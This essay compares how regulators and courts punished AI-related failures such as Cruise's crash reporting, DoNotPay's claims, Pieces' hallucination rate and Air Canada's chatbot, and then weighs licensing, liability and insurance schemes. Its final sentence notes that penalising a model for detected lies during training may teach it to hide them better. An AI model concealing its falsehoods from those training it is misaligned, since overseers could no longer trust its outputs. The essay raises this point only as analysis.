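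California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the crash. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two separate grounds. The first is that the cars were not safe for the public, because the taxi's movement after it first stopped suggested that they might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. The second is that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed it the day after the crash ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency.

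The DMV didn't estimate a failure rate or set one for Cruise to meet before returning. Cruise only had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. The suspension rested on both Cruise's driving and its lack of candor, though state rules allow a suspension on either ground alone, so nobody can tell whether the DMV would have acted as quickly if the driving had been the only problem.

The fines that followed were all for what Cruise reported or failed to report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first two written reports left out the dragging, and it paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. NHTSA penalized Cruise for the omission even though the agency had received the full video on the same day as the first report.

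Federal prosecutors then charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence the investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years. A third penalty came from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services. Cruise had offered $75,000, but the commission issued a ruling asking why the company shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld the full story. Cruise paid that amount, $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum allowed.

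These three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. NHTSA also investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the investigation because Cruise had recalled the software and gone out of business. The recall corrected what the cars did after a collision, so the agency never decided whether they had been cautious enough.

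IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* (2024) puts Cruise's private settlement with the pedestrian over the crash at a reported $8 million to $12 million, roughly four to six times the three fines combined. The suspension also ended Cruise's commercial service in California.

The consent order required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage in each postal area, its known traffic violations, and the safety metrics and thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or cut back. These reports would have provided some of the evidence that the suspension lacked, although Cruise would have chosen the thresholds itself, and it shut down before the reports could show much. In penalizing Cruise for bad reporting, the regulator had at least asked for measurements of the driving.

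### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" for $36 every two months. It promised "ironclad" demand letters and the ability to sue anyone at the press of a button. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, charged the company with making false and unsupported claims.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, when an assault victim chose "Sue Now", the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident, gave an irrelevant stock reply to anything the victim added, and produced a half-page letter demanding money. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The company's website also credited the *Los Angeles Times* with a quotation from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young people.

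The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed like a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The agency did not measure how often DoNotPay's letters were wrong. The law requires a company to have evidence for an advertised ability when it makes the claim, so a company that hasn't tested that ability is in a weak position even if the product turns out to work.

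Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The company must also keep any test results that contradict its advertising.

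This standard applies to evidence, not to legal work. DoNotPay could keep selling poor letters if it described them honestly. When a member of the public asked the FTC to require warnings about inaccurate advice, it declined, replying that the order was designed to stop the company from overstating its abilities. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) defended this limit, writing that Congress had empowered the FTC to punish deception in every industry, but not to regulate AI as such. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly against a system that gave accurate advice or was honestly sold as something less.

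### A hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it when the state attorney general investigated the company's advertising. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) quotes the company's advertised "severe hallucination rate" of "<.001%", also stated as "<1 per 100,000". A hallucination here is an incorrect or misleading output. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised the same limit for its "critical" hallucination rate.

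The rate means little until the company specifies which errors count as severe and whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or something else. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, fewer than 54 of them should contain a severe error. If it is per sentence and a summary has 20 sentences, there could be more than 1,000 severe errors. Whoever counts the errors would also need the full records, since nobody can tell from a summary alone that it has left out an allergy.

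Showing that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe error takes about 300,000 summaries without one, by the rule of three. A clinician spending five minutes on each would need 25,000 hours to check them. Refuting the claim could take much less work. If it were true, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing any severe error, so finding even one would be strong evidence against it.

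Texas concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. The settlement did not resolve the dispute over the true rate. It requires Pieces to disclose clearly what any advertised metric means, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures.

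Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing. The agreement lasts five years, and the company told HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one. That is a light outcome for a claim that may have affected how carefully hospital staff checked summaries of their patients' conditions. The disclosure duty is still useful, because a hospital that knows the definition can check a sample of its own summaries. An audit would be better if the auditor also examined whether the definition was sensible, since a company can truthfully report a very low rate by counting very few errors as severe.

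### Names and licences

California's DMV also brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both refer to driver-assistance features that need a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV gave the company time to change its marketing first. Tesla disputed the finding but stopped using the name Autopilot to market its cars in California. In February 2026, the DMV said it would not suspend the licences.

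The DMV didn't have to show that the software drove badly. A driver-assistance system can be excellent at keeping a car in its lane and still have a name that leads people to stop watching the road. In the terms used for the prescription system, the name affects the share of errors that the human supervisor catches, and therefore how safe the car and driver are together.

A claim to hold a professional licence is easier to disprove than a claim about quality. In 2026, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot presented as a licensed physician. Anyone can check a claimed licence against the state's register without asking doctors to assess the chatbot's advice. Even if the advice is good, a patient who believes she is talking to a physician will assume that somebody has examined the adviser's competence and can revoke its licence. The suit is an allegation, so it doesn't show what a court will punish.

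### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Courts have punished people for relying on AI much more often than they have punished its makers, because hundreds of lawyers and litigants have filed documents citing nonexistent cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early example, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. A public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had more than 500 cases of AI-invented material by the end of 2025. These cases come from many countries and include people who represented themselves, so the total isn't a count of disciplined lawyers.

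*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) is one of the strictest American decisions on lawyers' use of AI. A lawyer defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions without checking them. Judge Anna Manasco found that fines and public embarrassment were not deterring other lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give her decision to their clients and to the judges in their other cases.

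In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. It fined the lawyer $10,000. The court refused the opposing lawyers' request for costs, partly because they hadn't noticed the fabricated quotations either.

A lawyer who signs a document has a duty to check it, whether the software is wrong once in ten citations or once in ten thousand. None of these judges therefore needed to know how often ChatGPT invents cases. This rule suits citations because a lawyer can look one up in a minute or two. It would suit the physician in the prescription example less well, because she can't check what the patient told the system without repeating the interview.

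### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a customer who had relied on the chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy, set out on another page of the same site, didn't allow claims after travel.

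Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had given false information without taking reasonable care and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

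The tribunal didn't ask how often the chatbot was right. An airline whose chatbot answered 99.9 per cent of questions correctly could lose the same case, though it might have a better argument that it had taken care. The tribunal ignored intent, as the proposed standard for negligent falsehoods does, but it assessed the company's care rather than the system's abilities.

Unlike the lawyers, Moffatt had no duty to check what the software told him. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. This division of responsibility seems fair, because a lawyer is paid to know the law and only the airline could correct the chatbot. A clinic whose system gives patients wrong information should expect to be treated more like Air Canada than like its passenger.

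### A jury verdict over a crash

Courts sometimes punish poor performance severely. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone when his car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend.

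The jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn users adequately. It put the victims' losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for 33 per cent, or about $43 million, and the driver for the rest. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal. Tesla's total of about $243 million is more than 100 times Cruise's three fines and DoNotPay's payment combined.

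In the Tesla Autopilot case, the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's own statements had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. The jury found fault with the design as well as the warnings, so the case concerned both the system itself and how Tesla communicated its limits. The jury reached its verdict without deciding how many crashes per million miles would have been acceptable.

### The cases compared

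| Failure | Party held responsible | Legal basis | Penalty | Measured standard of competence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi dragged a pedestrian | Cruise | State permit rules, federal recall law | Suspension (one of two grounds), recall | No |
| Reports omitted the dragging | Cruise | State and federal reporting law, criminal law | $2.1 million, suspension (other ground) | No |
| Untested "robot lawyer" claims | DoNotPay | Federal ban on deceptive practices | $193,000 | No, but future claims need evidence |
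| Disputed hallucination rate | Pieces | Texas consumer protection law | No payment, disclosure duties | No |
| Misleading feature names | Tesla | California vehicle advertising law | 30-day suspension, avoided | No |
| Invented citations | Lawyers | Court rules and powers | Fines, reprimands, removal from case | No |
| Wrong advice on fares | Air Canada | Negligent misrepresentation | C$812 | No, reasonable care |
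| Chatbot presented as a physician | None yet (Pennsylvania's allegation) | Suit over claimed licence | None yet | No |
| Fatal crash with Autopilot | Tesla 33%, driver 67% | Product liability | About $243 million | No |

In these cases, regulators and courts compared a statement with the facts, examined one event closely, or asked whether somebody had taken enough care. None of them set an acceptable error rate and tested the system against it. Their methods can identify a bad failure, but a company can't learn from the decisions how many wrong renewals in 10,000 would be acceptable.

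### Are misleading claims easier to punish?

The Cruise case offers the best comparison because the same crash involved failures in both performance and reporting. All three fines were for incomplete or false reporting, and the investigation into whether the cars were cautious enough ended without a fine. DoNotPay also had to pay money over its claims, while Tesla had to change a product name and Pieces had to explain a figure it had advertised. On this evidence, regulators seem more willing to fine a company for what it says than for how its system performs.

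A large part of the reason is probably that misleading statements are easier to prove than incompetence. The DMV could show that Cruise had left something out by comparing a shortened video with the full one. To show that the cars were incompetent in general, it would have needed an acceptable failure rate and enough miles to measure the actual rate. A company that makes an extravagant claim makes the regulator's work even easier, because it has set the threshold itself. A few severe errors in 1,000 summaries would refute a promise of fewer than 1 in 100,000, but they wouldn't establish how many errors a hospital should tolerate.

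The law also treats the two failures differently. A recall requires a company to correct a defect, and American regulators largely reserve fines for companies that hide defects or respond too slowly. Waymo's recalls over gates, chains and school buses followed this pattern, as did Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on inattentive drivers. This arrangement makes sense because companies would have more to gain by concealing defects if every reported defect led to a fine.

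If recalls and suspensions count as punishment, the gap between how readily misleading claims and poor performance are punished becomes much smaller. California suspended Cruise within 22 days of the crash, but its first fine over the reports came more than eight months after the crash. Civil cases take longer but involve far larger sums; the Florida victims waited six years for a verdict. The hypothesis that misleading claims are punished more readily therefore holds for regulatory fines, but probably not for the total cost to companies. Cruise's payment to the pedestrian suggests that an unsafe product can be very expensive for a company even if it avoids fines by being honest about the product.

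### The failures nobody counted

These cases are a poor sample of AI failures. The FTC and the Texas attorney general enforce laws against deception, so their cases will nearly always be about claims. A company's advertisements are also public, whereas most of its system's errors are not. If companies make 100 misleading claims and their systems make 1,000 harmful errors, agencies might learn of every claim but only 1 error in 100. If they then punish a tenth of what they learn about, they will bring ten cases over claims and one over errors. They would look ten times as strict about claims despite treating both alike.

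Invented citations are common among punished AI errors partly because they are easy to catch. An opposing lawyer has a motive to look up every case in a brief, and a nonexistent case is hard to explain. Nobody has the same motive to check a hospital summary, where an invented test result looks like a real one. The number of sanctioned lawyers therefore doesn't establish that AI performs worse in law than in medicine. Calculating an error rate for law would also require a count of the filings lawyers prepared with AI.

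Private settlements hide other failures. Press reports about a famous crash revealed Cruise's payment to the pedestrian, but a clinic could pay a patient quietly and require her not to discuss it. Companies are most likely to settle privately when injuries are serious and the evidence is clear, because they have the most to lose from taking those cases to trial. This would make poor performance look less punished than it is.

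The public settlements also left the agencies' evidence untested against the companies' best defence. DoNotPay admitted nothing, Pieces denied the allegations, and neither case went to trial. A small company may settle a weak case because lawyers would cost more than the penalty. Cruise's admission in the criminal case is firmer evidence, because the company accepted responsibility for the false report. Even in that case, the public learned the full sequence of events because a camera had recorded it and another agency had told the DMV what the first video left out.

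## Licensing, liability and penalty schemes

The agencies and courts in past cases had no agreed error rate to hold a company to. Newer laws and proposals are meant to settle in advance what happens when an AI system fails. Four questions help to compare them: who sets the standard, who tests the system, what triggers a sanction, and who pays.

### A licence to practise

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing generative AI in medicine much as American states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who work under varying degrees of supervision. They wrote while Congress was considering a bill to let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently reviews medical software as a device, and Dattani explains in *From Software to Practitioner* (2025) why this suits generative AI badly.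 Device review is designed for software that stays the same, has one narrow use and comes from one manufacturer, whereas a language model changes often, may be used both to read scans and to set doses, and may combine the work of several companies.

According to a summary from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, the developer first has the model tested on a list of competencies, in what the proposal calls AI national board examinations. For the prescription system, the list might include spotting drug interactions and noticing that a blood test is overdue.

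The next step is a supervised pilot, which the proposal compares to a doctor's residency, in health systems that a national body has accredited for the purpose. This would improve on Utah's pilot, where the vendor's own physicians judge its product. However, the summary does not give the number of patients, and a pilot with 250 patients would leave the same 1.2 per cent bound as Utah's first phase.

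The licence then states a scope of practice, meaning the functions, patients and degree of autonomy it covers, with guidance on how a clinician should supervise each function. One system might be allowed to renew blood-pressure tablets for stable adults alone and blood thinners only with a physician's approval, but not to start new drugs. Each hospital can set tighter limits, and its own committee monitors local results and can switch the model off if it misses the hospital's thresholds. This monitoring could catch a fault that rarely matters elsewhere, such as mishandling a dangerous pair of drugs that one hospital prescribes often.

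Every year the model has to pass updated benchmarks for each competency, and the board reviews reports of its clinical performance. The board also handles complaints and can put a system on probation, order a software patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public database lists these actions. Bressman and his co-authors would prefer a new federal board, but they also describe a version in which the FDA still does the first assessment and state medical boards handle discipline.

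The supervising clinician and her institution are liable when a system has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function, and the developer is liable when the system works more independently. This would give developers a reason to keep a nominal supervisor in place. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that American law already concentrates liability on clinicians for errors they have little chance of detecting. It proposes letting the developer's share of liability rise as a system becomes freer from "meaningful human review". Ten seconds of a physician's time per renewal shouldn't count as meaningful review, and a board could test a physician's review by measuring how many planted errors she catches. If she catches 5 per cent of them, the system is autonomous, even if it is licensed as supervised.

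### National and state versions

In *JAMA* in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed licensing clinical AI, and they want Congress to make it national. According to Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, their proposal concerns AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. The licence would last one or two years and might let the system take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe alone.

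The median is hard for people to reach, but probably not for current models, since older ones already scored above 90 per cent on questions from these exams. The supervised period would therefore provide nearly all the evidence for telling good systems from bad ones, and the number of patients in it matters far more than the exam score.

A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would certify systems, and its certificates would bind the states. States would keep control of matters such as supervision and enforcement. National oversight would make rare faults easier to detect. If a fault harms 1 patient in 100,000 and each of 50 states sees 20,000 renewals a year, a single state would see about one case every five years, while a national office would see ten a year. But a badly chosen national standard would affect every state at once.

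The Cicero Institute, an American think tank, wrote the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) as a model bill for states that want to move faster. It would license the company that runs the system. Each new company would get a provisional licence, normally for two years, during which the state could cap patient numbers or require physician review. To earn a full licence, the system would have to do at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same or a similar specialty, which is closer to a good doctor than to an average one. A state official would turn this standard into published benchmarks, and could later fine the company or restrict, suspend or revoke its licence.

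Other clauses favour companies that want to enter the market. If the official misses the deadline for deciding an application, usually 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. This licence lasts for 90 days or until the official decides. Any general rule that materially restricts licensed systems needs written evidence of a safety risk and six of the nine votes on an advisory board, but relaxing a rule doesn't need that majority. The bill's supporting summary says the supermajority should keep professional turf wars out of safety decisions. Doctors may well try to protect their incomes, but clinicians hold only four of the nine seats, so they couldn't pass a restriction by themselves even under a simple majority rule. The six-vote requirement also allows the four specialists in fields such as health technology and AI to block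 a restriction.

The bill also lifts limits on patient numbers and location for people with several chronic conditions or poor access to care, if a physician refers them or attests to their need. Some of these patients have no good alternative. But in the clinic example, sicker patients had ten times as many wrong renewals as stable ones, so the exemption would admit the riskiest cases first. Physician review could still apply to these patients, and a careful state would require it.

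ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, posted by the association of state legislators, was still a draft for members to debate in June 2026. Its summary describes penalties for misrepresenting what an AI can do, but the corresponding clause covers only false claims to hold a licence. False safety data might still lead to discipline for breaking the state's rules.

### Problems with licensing AI like doctors

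Annual retesting has the weaknesses of any benchmark. If the board reuses its questions, models may train on the answers, and if it writes new ones each year, a lower score may only mean the questions got harder. Keeping a private set of old questions alongside the new ones would help. The reports of clinical performance are better evidence, provided somebody independent counts the failures.

A doctor's competence usually changes little in the months after an exam, but a vendor can replace an AI model overnight. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) recommends reassessing a system after every material change as well as at fixed intervals. It adds that someone outside the team using the system should be able to trigger a review. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. To help decide, a board could require the vendor to run the old and new versions on the same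 10,000 past requests. If the versions disagree on 50, doctors can read those 50 and see which version was right. This doesn't replace new testing, but it takes little enough work to do for every update.

Investigators also need the version of the system that made the mistake. The Cicero bill requires companies to keep each version for two years, but it exempts parts from other suppliers that the company can't access, including general-purpose language models. The record of a product built on such a model could therefore be missing its most important part.

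Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the first proposal "a clever thought experiment" in an editorial published alongside it, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They doubt that boards could acquire the necessary expertise in AI. Boards can hire engineers, though, so a lack of expertise seems a reason to fund boards properly rather than to abandon the idea. Rittenberg and colleagues also expect that a central regulator would still have to look for a model's particular dangers before release, and they think the question of who should be liable for errors remains difficult.

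Licensing may also favour large companies. Suppose a licence requires 3,000 reviewed cases in each of 20 drug classes. At five minutes a case and $120 an hour, the review costs $600,000. A company that handles 10 million renewals a year can recover this in a year with 6 cents per renewal, while one that handles 100,000 needs $6, more than the $4 that patients in Utah pay. Public funding for the supervised pilots would reduce this advantage without lowering the standard.

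Wide use can also make an AI system harder to suspend. A suspended doctor's patients can usually find another doctor, but suspending a system that 2,000 clinics rely on disrupts all of them on the same day. A board may therefore hesitate even when the evidence for suspension is good. Patches, probation and limits on particular drugs let the board act without shutting down the whole system. For example, it could stop the system from renewing blood thinners but let it keep renewing hay-fever tablets.

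### Britain's separate penalties for bad driving and false information

Britain has gone further than these proposals by putting its scheme for self-driving vehicles into law. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal on the road. Ministers set the safety standard, with Parliament's approval, and the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle meets it.

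A sanction doesn't require a measured failure rate. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver, or would bring a penalty charge. There is no need to consider state of mind. A single infraction, such as running a red light, allows the Secretary of State to order a fix, require compensation, fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Suspicion alone is enough to suspend the authorisation temporarily during an inquiry.

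| What happened | Possible consequence | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle commits a traffic infraction, or the company breaks a requirement | Suspension or withdrawal of authorisation | 8 |
| As above | Order to fix the problem, compensation, fine | 34–36 |
| The company ignores an official demand for information, or answers it falsely | Up to 2 years in prison, or a fine | 20 |
| The company gives false safety information or withholds what it must provide | Up to 5 years in prison, or a fine | 24 |
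| The missing or false information hid a risk that later killed or seriously injured someone | Up to 14 years in prison, or a fine | 25 |

A company faces regulatory penalties if its vehicle drives badly, but it commits a crime if it gives false safety information or fails to provide safety information. The person it nominates as responsible for its information can also be guilty, as can senior managers who consent to the offence or connive in it.

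The difference makes sense if the regulator depends on companies to report their own faults. Suppose a company that reports a fault pays R. If it hides the fault, it has a chance d of getting caught and then pays C. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

R < dC.

If reporting a fault costs £1 million and the regulator discovers one hidden fault in five, the penalty for concealment has to exceed £5 million to deter it. The Act also limits the risk of answering questions truthfully. Prosecutors generally can't use a person's answers to an official notice as evidence against them, except in a case about giving false information.

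Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. This standard resembles the one Evans and colleagues proposed for negligent falsehoods, but it covers what a company tells the regulator rather than what an AI system tells its users.

Leaving the dragging out of crash reports, as Cruise did, would probably be an offence under section 24, since a reasonable observer who knew about it would have thought the cars less safe. The aggravated offence would apply only if the same kind of accident then injured somebody else. Under the Act, a company can't be both convicted and fined for the same conduct, but it could still be fined for the driving and prosecuted for hiding what happened.

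None of these powers was in force at the end of May 2026, and the government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to implement the Act in 2027. The Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the consultation on the draft closed only in September, as Bourne (2026) notes in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Two smaller sets of provisions have already started, and a third will follow in January 2027:

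| Provision | In force from |
|---|---|
| Offence of tampering with a vehicle extended to self-driving software (sections 55 and 56) | 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services (Part 5), without civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules (section 84) | 15 May 2026 |
| Marketing terms reserved for authorised vehicles (regulations under section 78) | 7 January 2027 |

The first date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, the second from its *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, and the third from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Given these dates, Britain will probably police the names of driving features, the issue in California's case against Tesla, before it can fine a company for how its vehicle drives.

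The maximum fine is also undecided. Ministers must set it by regulation and may tie it to a company's turnover. They have asked for views on it in *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* and commissioned *Automated vehicles and sanctions systems*, a study of how penalties promote compliance. A maximum that is large for a start-up might be trivial for a global carmaker, which is a good argument for using turnover.

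### European fines and defective products

The European Union's AI Act sets higher maximum fines for breaching duties on high-risk AI systems than for misleading the authorities. Under Article 99, a company that breaches its duties for a high-risk system, including the duty of "appropriate" accuracy, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Misleading the authorities when they ask for information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent. Prohibited uses of AI carry the largest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent. In each case the limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small companies.

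A company with a turnover of €400 million that has breached its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million if it admits the breach. If it misleads the authorities and is caught, it risks up to €22.5 million for both breaches together. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the expected maximum is only €4.5 million, so the company risks less by lying. Actual fines would differ from these maximums, and authorities take cooperation into account when they set them. National criminal law may also apply. Even so, Britain's penalties give a company a much clearer reason to be candid.

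These fines do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Broadly, the earlier date covers uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a clinic would have to rely on those safety laws.

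The new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer remains responsible for updates under its control, so it can't avoid liability for them by arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

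The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped the Air Canada passenger who missed his discount.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the prescription system makes 2 wrong renewals in 10,000 requests, and one of them injures a patient. Her lawyer could argue that software should never overlook a missing blood test. The company could reply that the clinic's doctors make 5 such mistakes in the same number of requests and that nobody is entitled to perfection. The patient no longer has to prove carelessness, but the court still has to decide what to compare the system with. Postponing the AI Act's duties also makes her case slightly harder, because she can't yet use a breach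 of them to establish a defect.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who tests | What triggers a sanction | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues (proposal) | Ideally a federal licensing board | Examiners, then accredited hospitals | Complaints or missed thresholds | Clinician and hospital, or the developer of a more autonomous system |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (proposal) | Federal office | Examiners, then reviewing clinicians | Poor results in monitoring or at renewal | Responsibility falls partly on the institution using it |
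| Cicero Institute (model bill) | State official, with a board vote on restrictions | Company reports, state audits | Care below standard, or broken rules | Licensed company and its insurer |
| Automated Vehicles Act (mostly not in force) | Ministers and Parliament | Secretary of State | One infraction, a broken requirement or false information | Company responsible for the vehicle or its operation |
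| EU AI Act (high-risk duties postponed) | EU law and standards bodies | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Breach of a duty | Company in breach |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Courts and safety law | Court, from the evidence | Damage caused by a defect | Manufacturer |

### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a well-known test that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In the clinic example, 10,000 requests from stable patients lead to 8,830 renewals for a physician to review. Reviewing them at $10 each costs about $88,000 and prevents 8 wrong renewals. Skipping the review would therefore be negligent if an average wrong renewal does more than about $11,000 of harm, which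 is plausible for a blood thinner but not for a hay-fever tablet.

Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In the example, 2 wrong renewals still get through when the company is careful, and it would pay for both under strict liability but for neither under negligence. Either rule gives the company the same reason to review renewals, since review costs less than the harm it prevents. Strict liability also gives it a reason to look for improvements that no court would think to demand, and to stay out of uses where the remaining harm exceeds the benefit. The court is also spared from deciding what a careful AI company would have done, which is hard while practice is changing quickly.

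Strict liability can discourage useful systems, though. If the prescription system replaces doctors who make 5 wrong renewals but pay only for the careless ones, it could cost more to insure than the doctors even while harming fewer patients. Applying strict liability to both would remove this distortion, but few legislatures seem likely to impose it on doctors.

Neither rule deters a company that can't pay. A start-up with $1 million in assets would lose little more by causing $50 million of harm than by causing $1 million. Compulsory insurance ensures that somebody can compensate the victims. It can also preserve the incentive to be careful if the premium rises with the risk, but a flat premium mostly removes that incentive.

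Britain uses insurance in this way for self-driving vehicles. A 2018 law made the insurer liable for damage an automated vehicle causes, according to Truck and Bus Builder's *The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2025). The injured person is paid without having to investigate the software, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) explains that this law is already in force alongside the 2024 Act. No vehicles have been authorised yet, so insurers have no experience with them. They will need recorded data showing whether the car or a person was driving when a crash happened.

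An insurer has to estimate a failure rate, which is difficult for a new system. Suppose a wrong renewal costs $15,000 on average. If 2 in 10,000 requests fail, the expected cost is $3 per request. After 250 trials without a failure, however, the rate could still be 1.2 per cent, which would cost $180 per request. An insurer that trusts the vendor would charge too little if the vendor is wrong, but a premium based on the worst case would make a $4 service impossible. A sensible insurer would cover a few thousand patients at first and revise the premium as results came in, much as a regulator would stage a release.

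Malpractice cover that suits one doctor may be far too small for software. The Cicero bill gives $3 million a year in total as an example of cover, but requires companies to take their scale into account. If 2 in 10,000 requests led to a wrong renewal, and each wrong renewal cost $15,000, a system would use up that sum after a million requests. The bill also caps damages for pain and other non-economic losses during the provisional period, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. The cap would most affect patients such as retired people, who lose little income when a bleed disables them.

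### Whether sanctioning the system deters anyone

Suspending an AI prescription system protects patients by taking it out of use. A suspended doctor also loses income and standing, which can deter other doctors. The system presumably has nothing comparable to lose, so penalties can only deter the people who build, sell and use it. Repairing the system after a failure can change how it behaves, but this is closer to a recall than to a punishment. Penalising a model for detected lies during training may teach it to hide them better.

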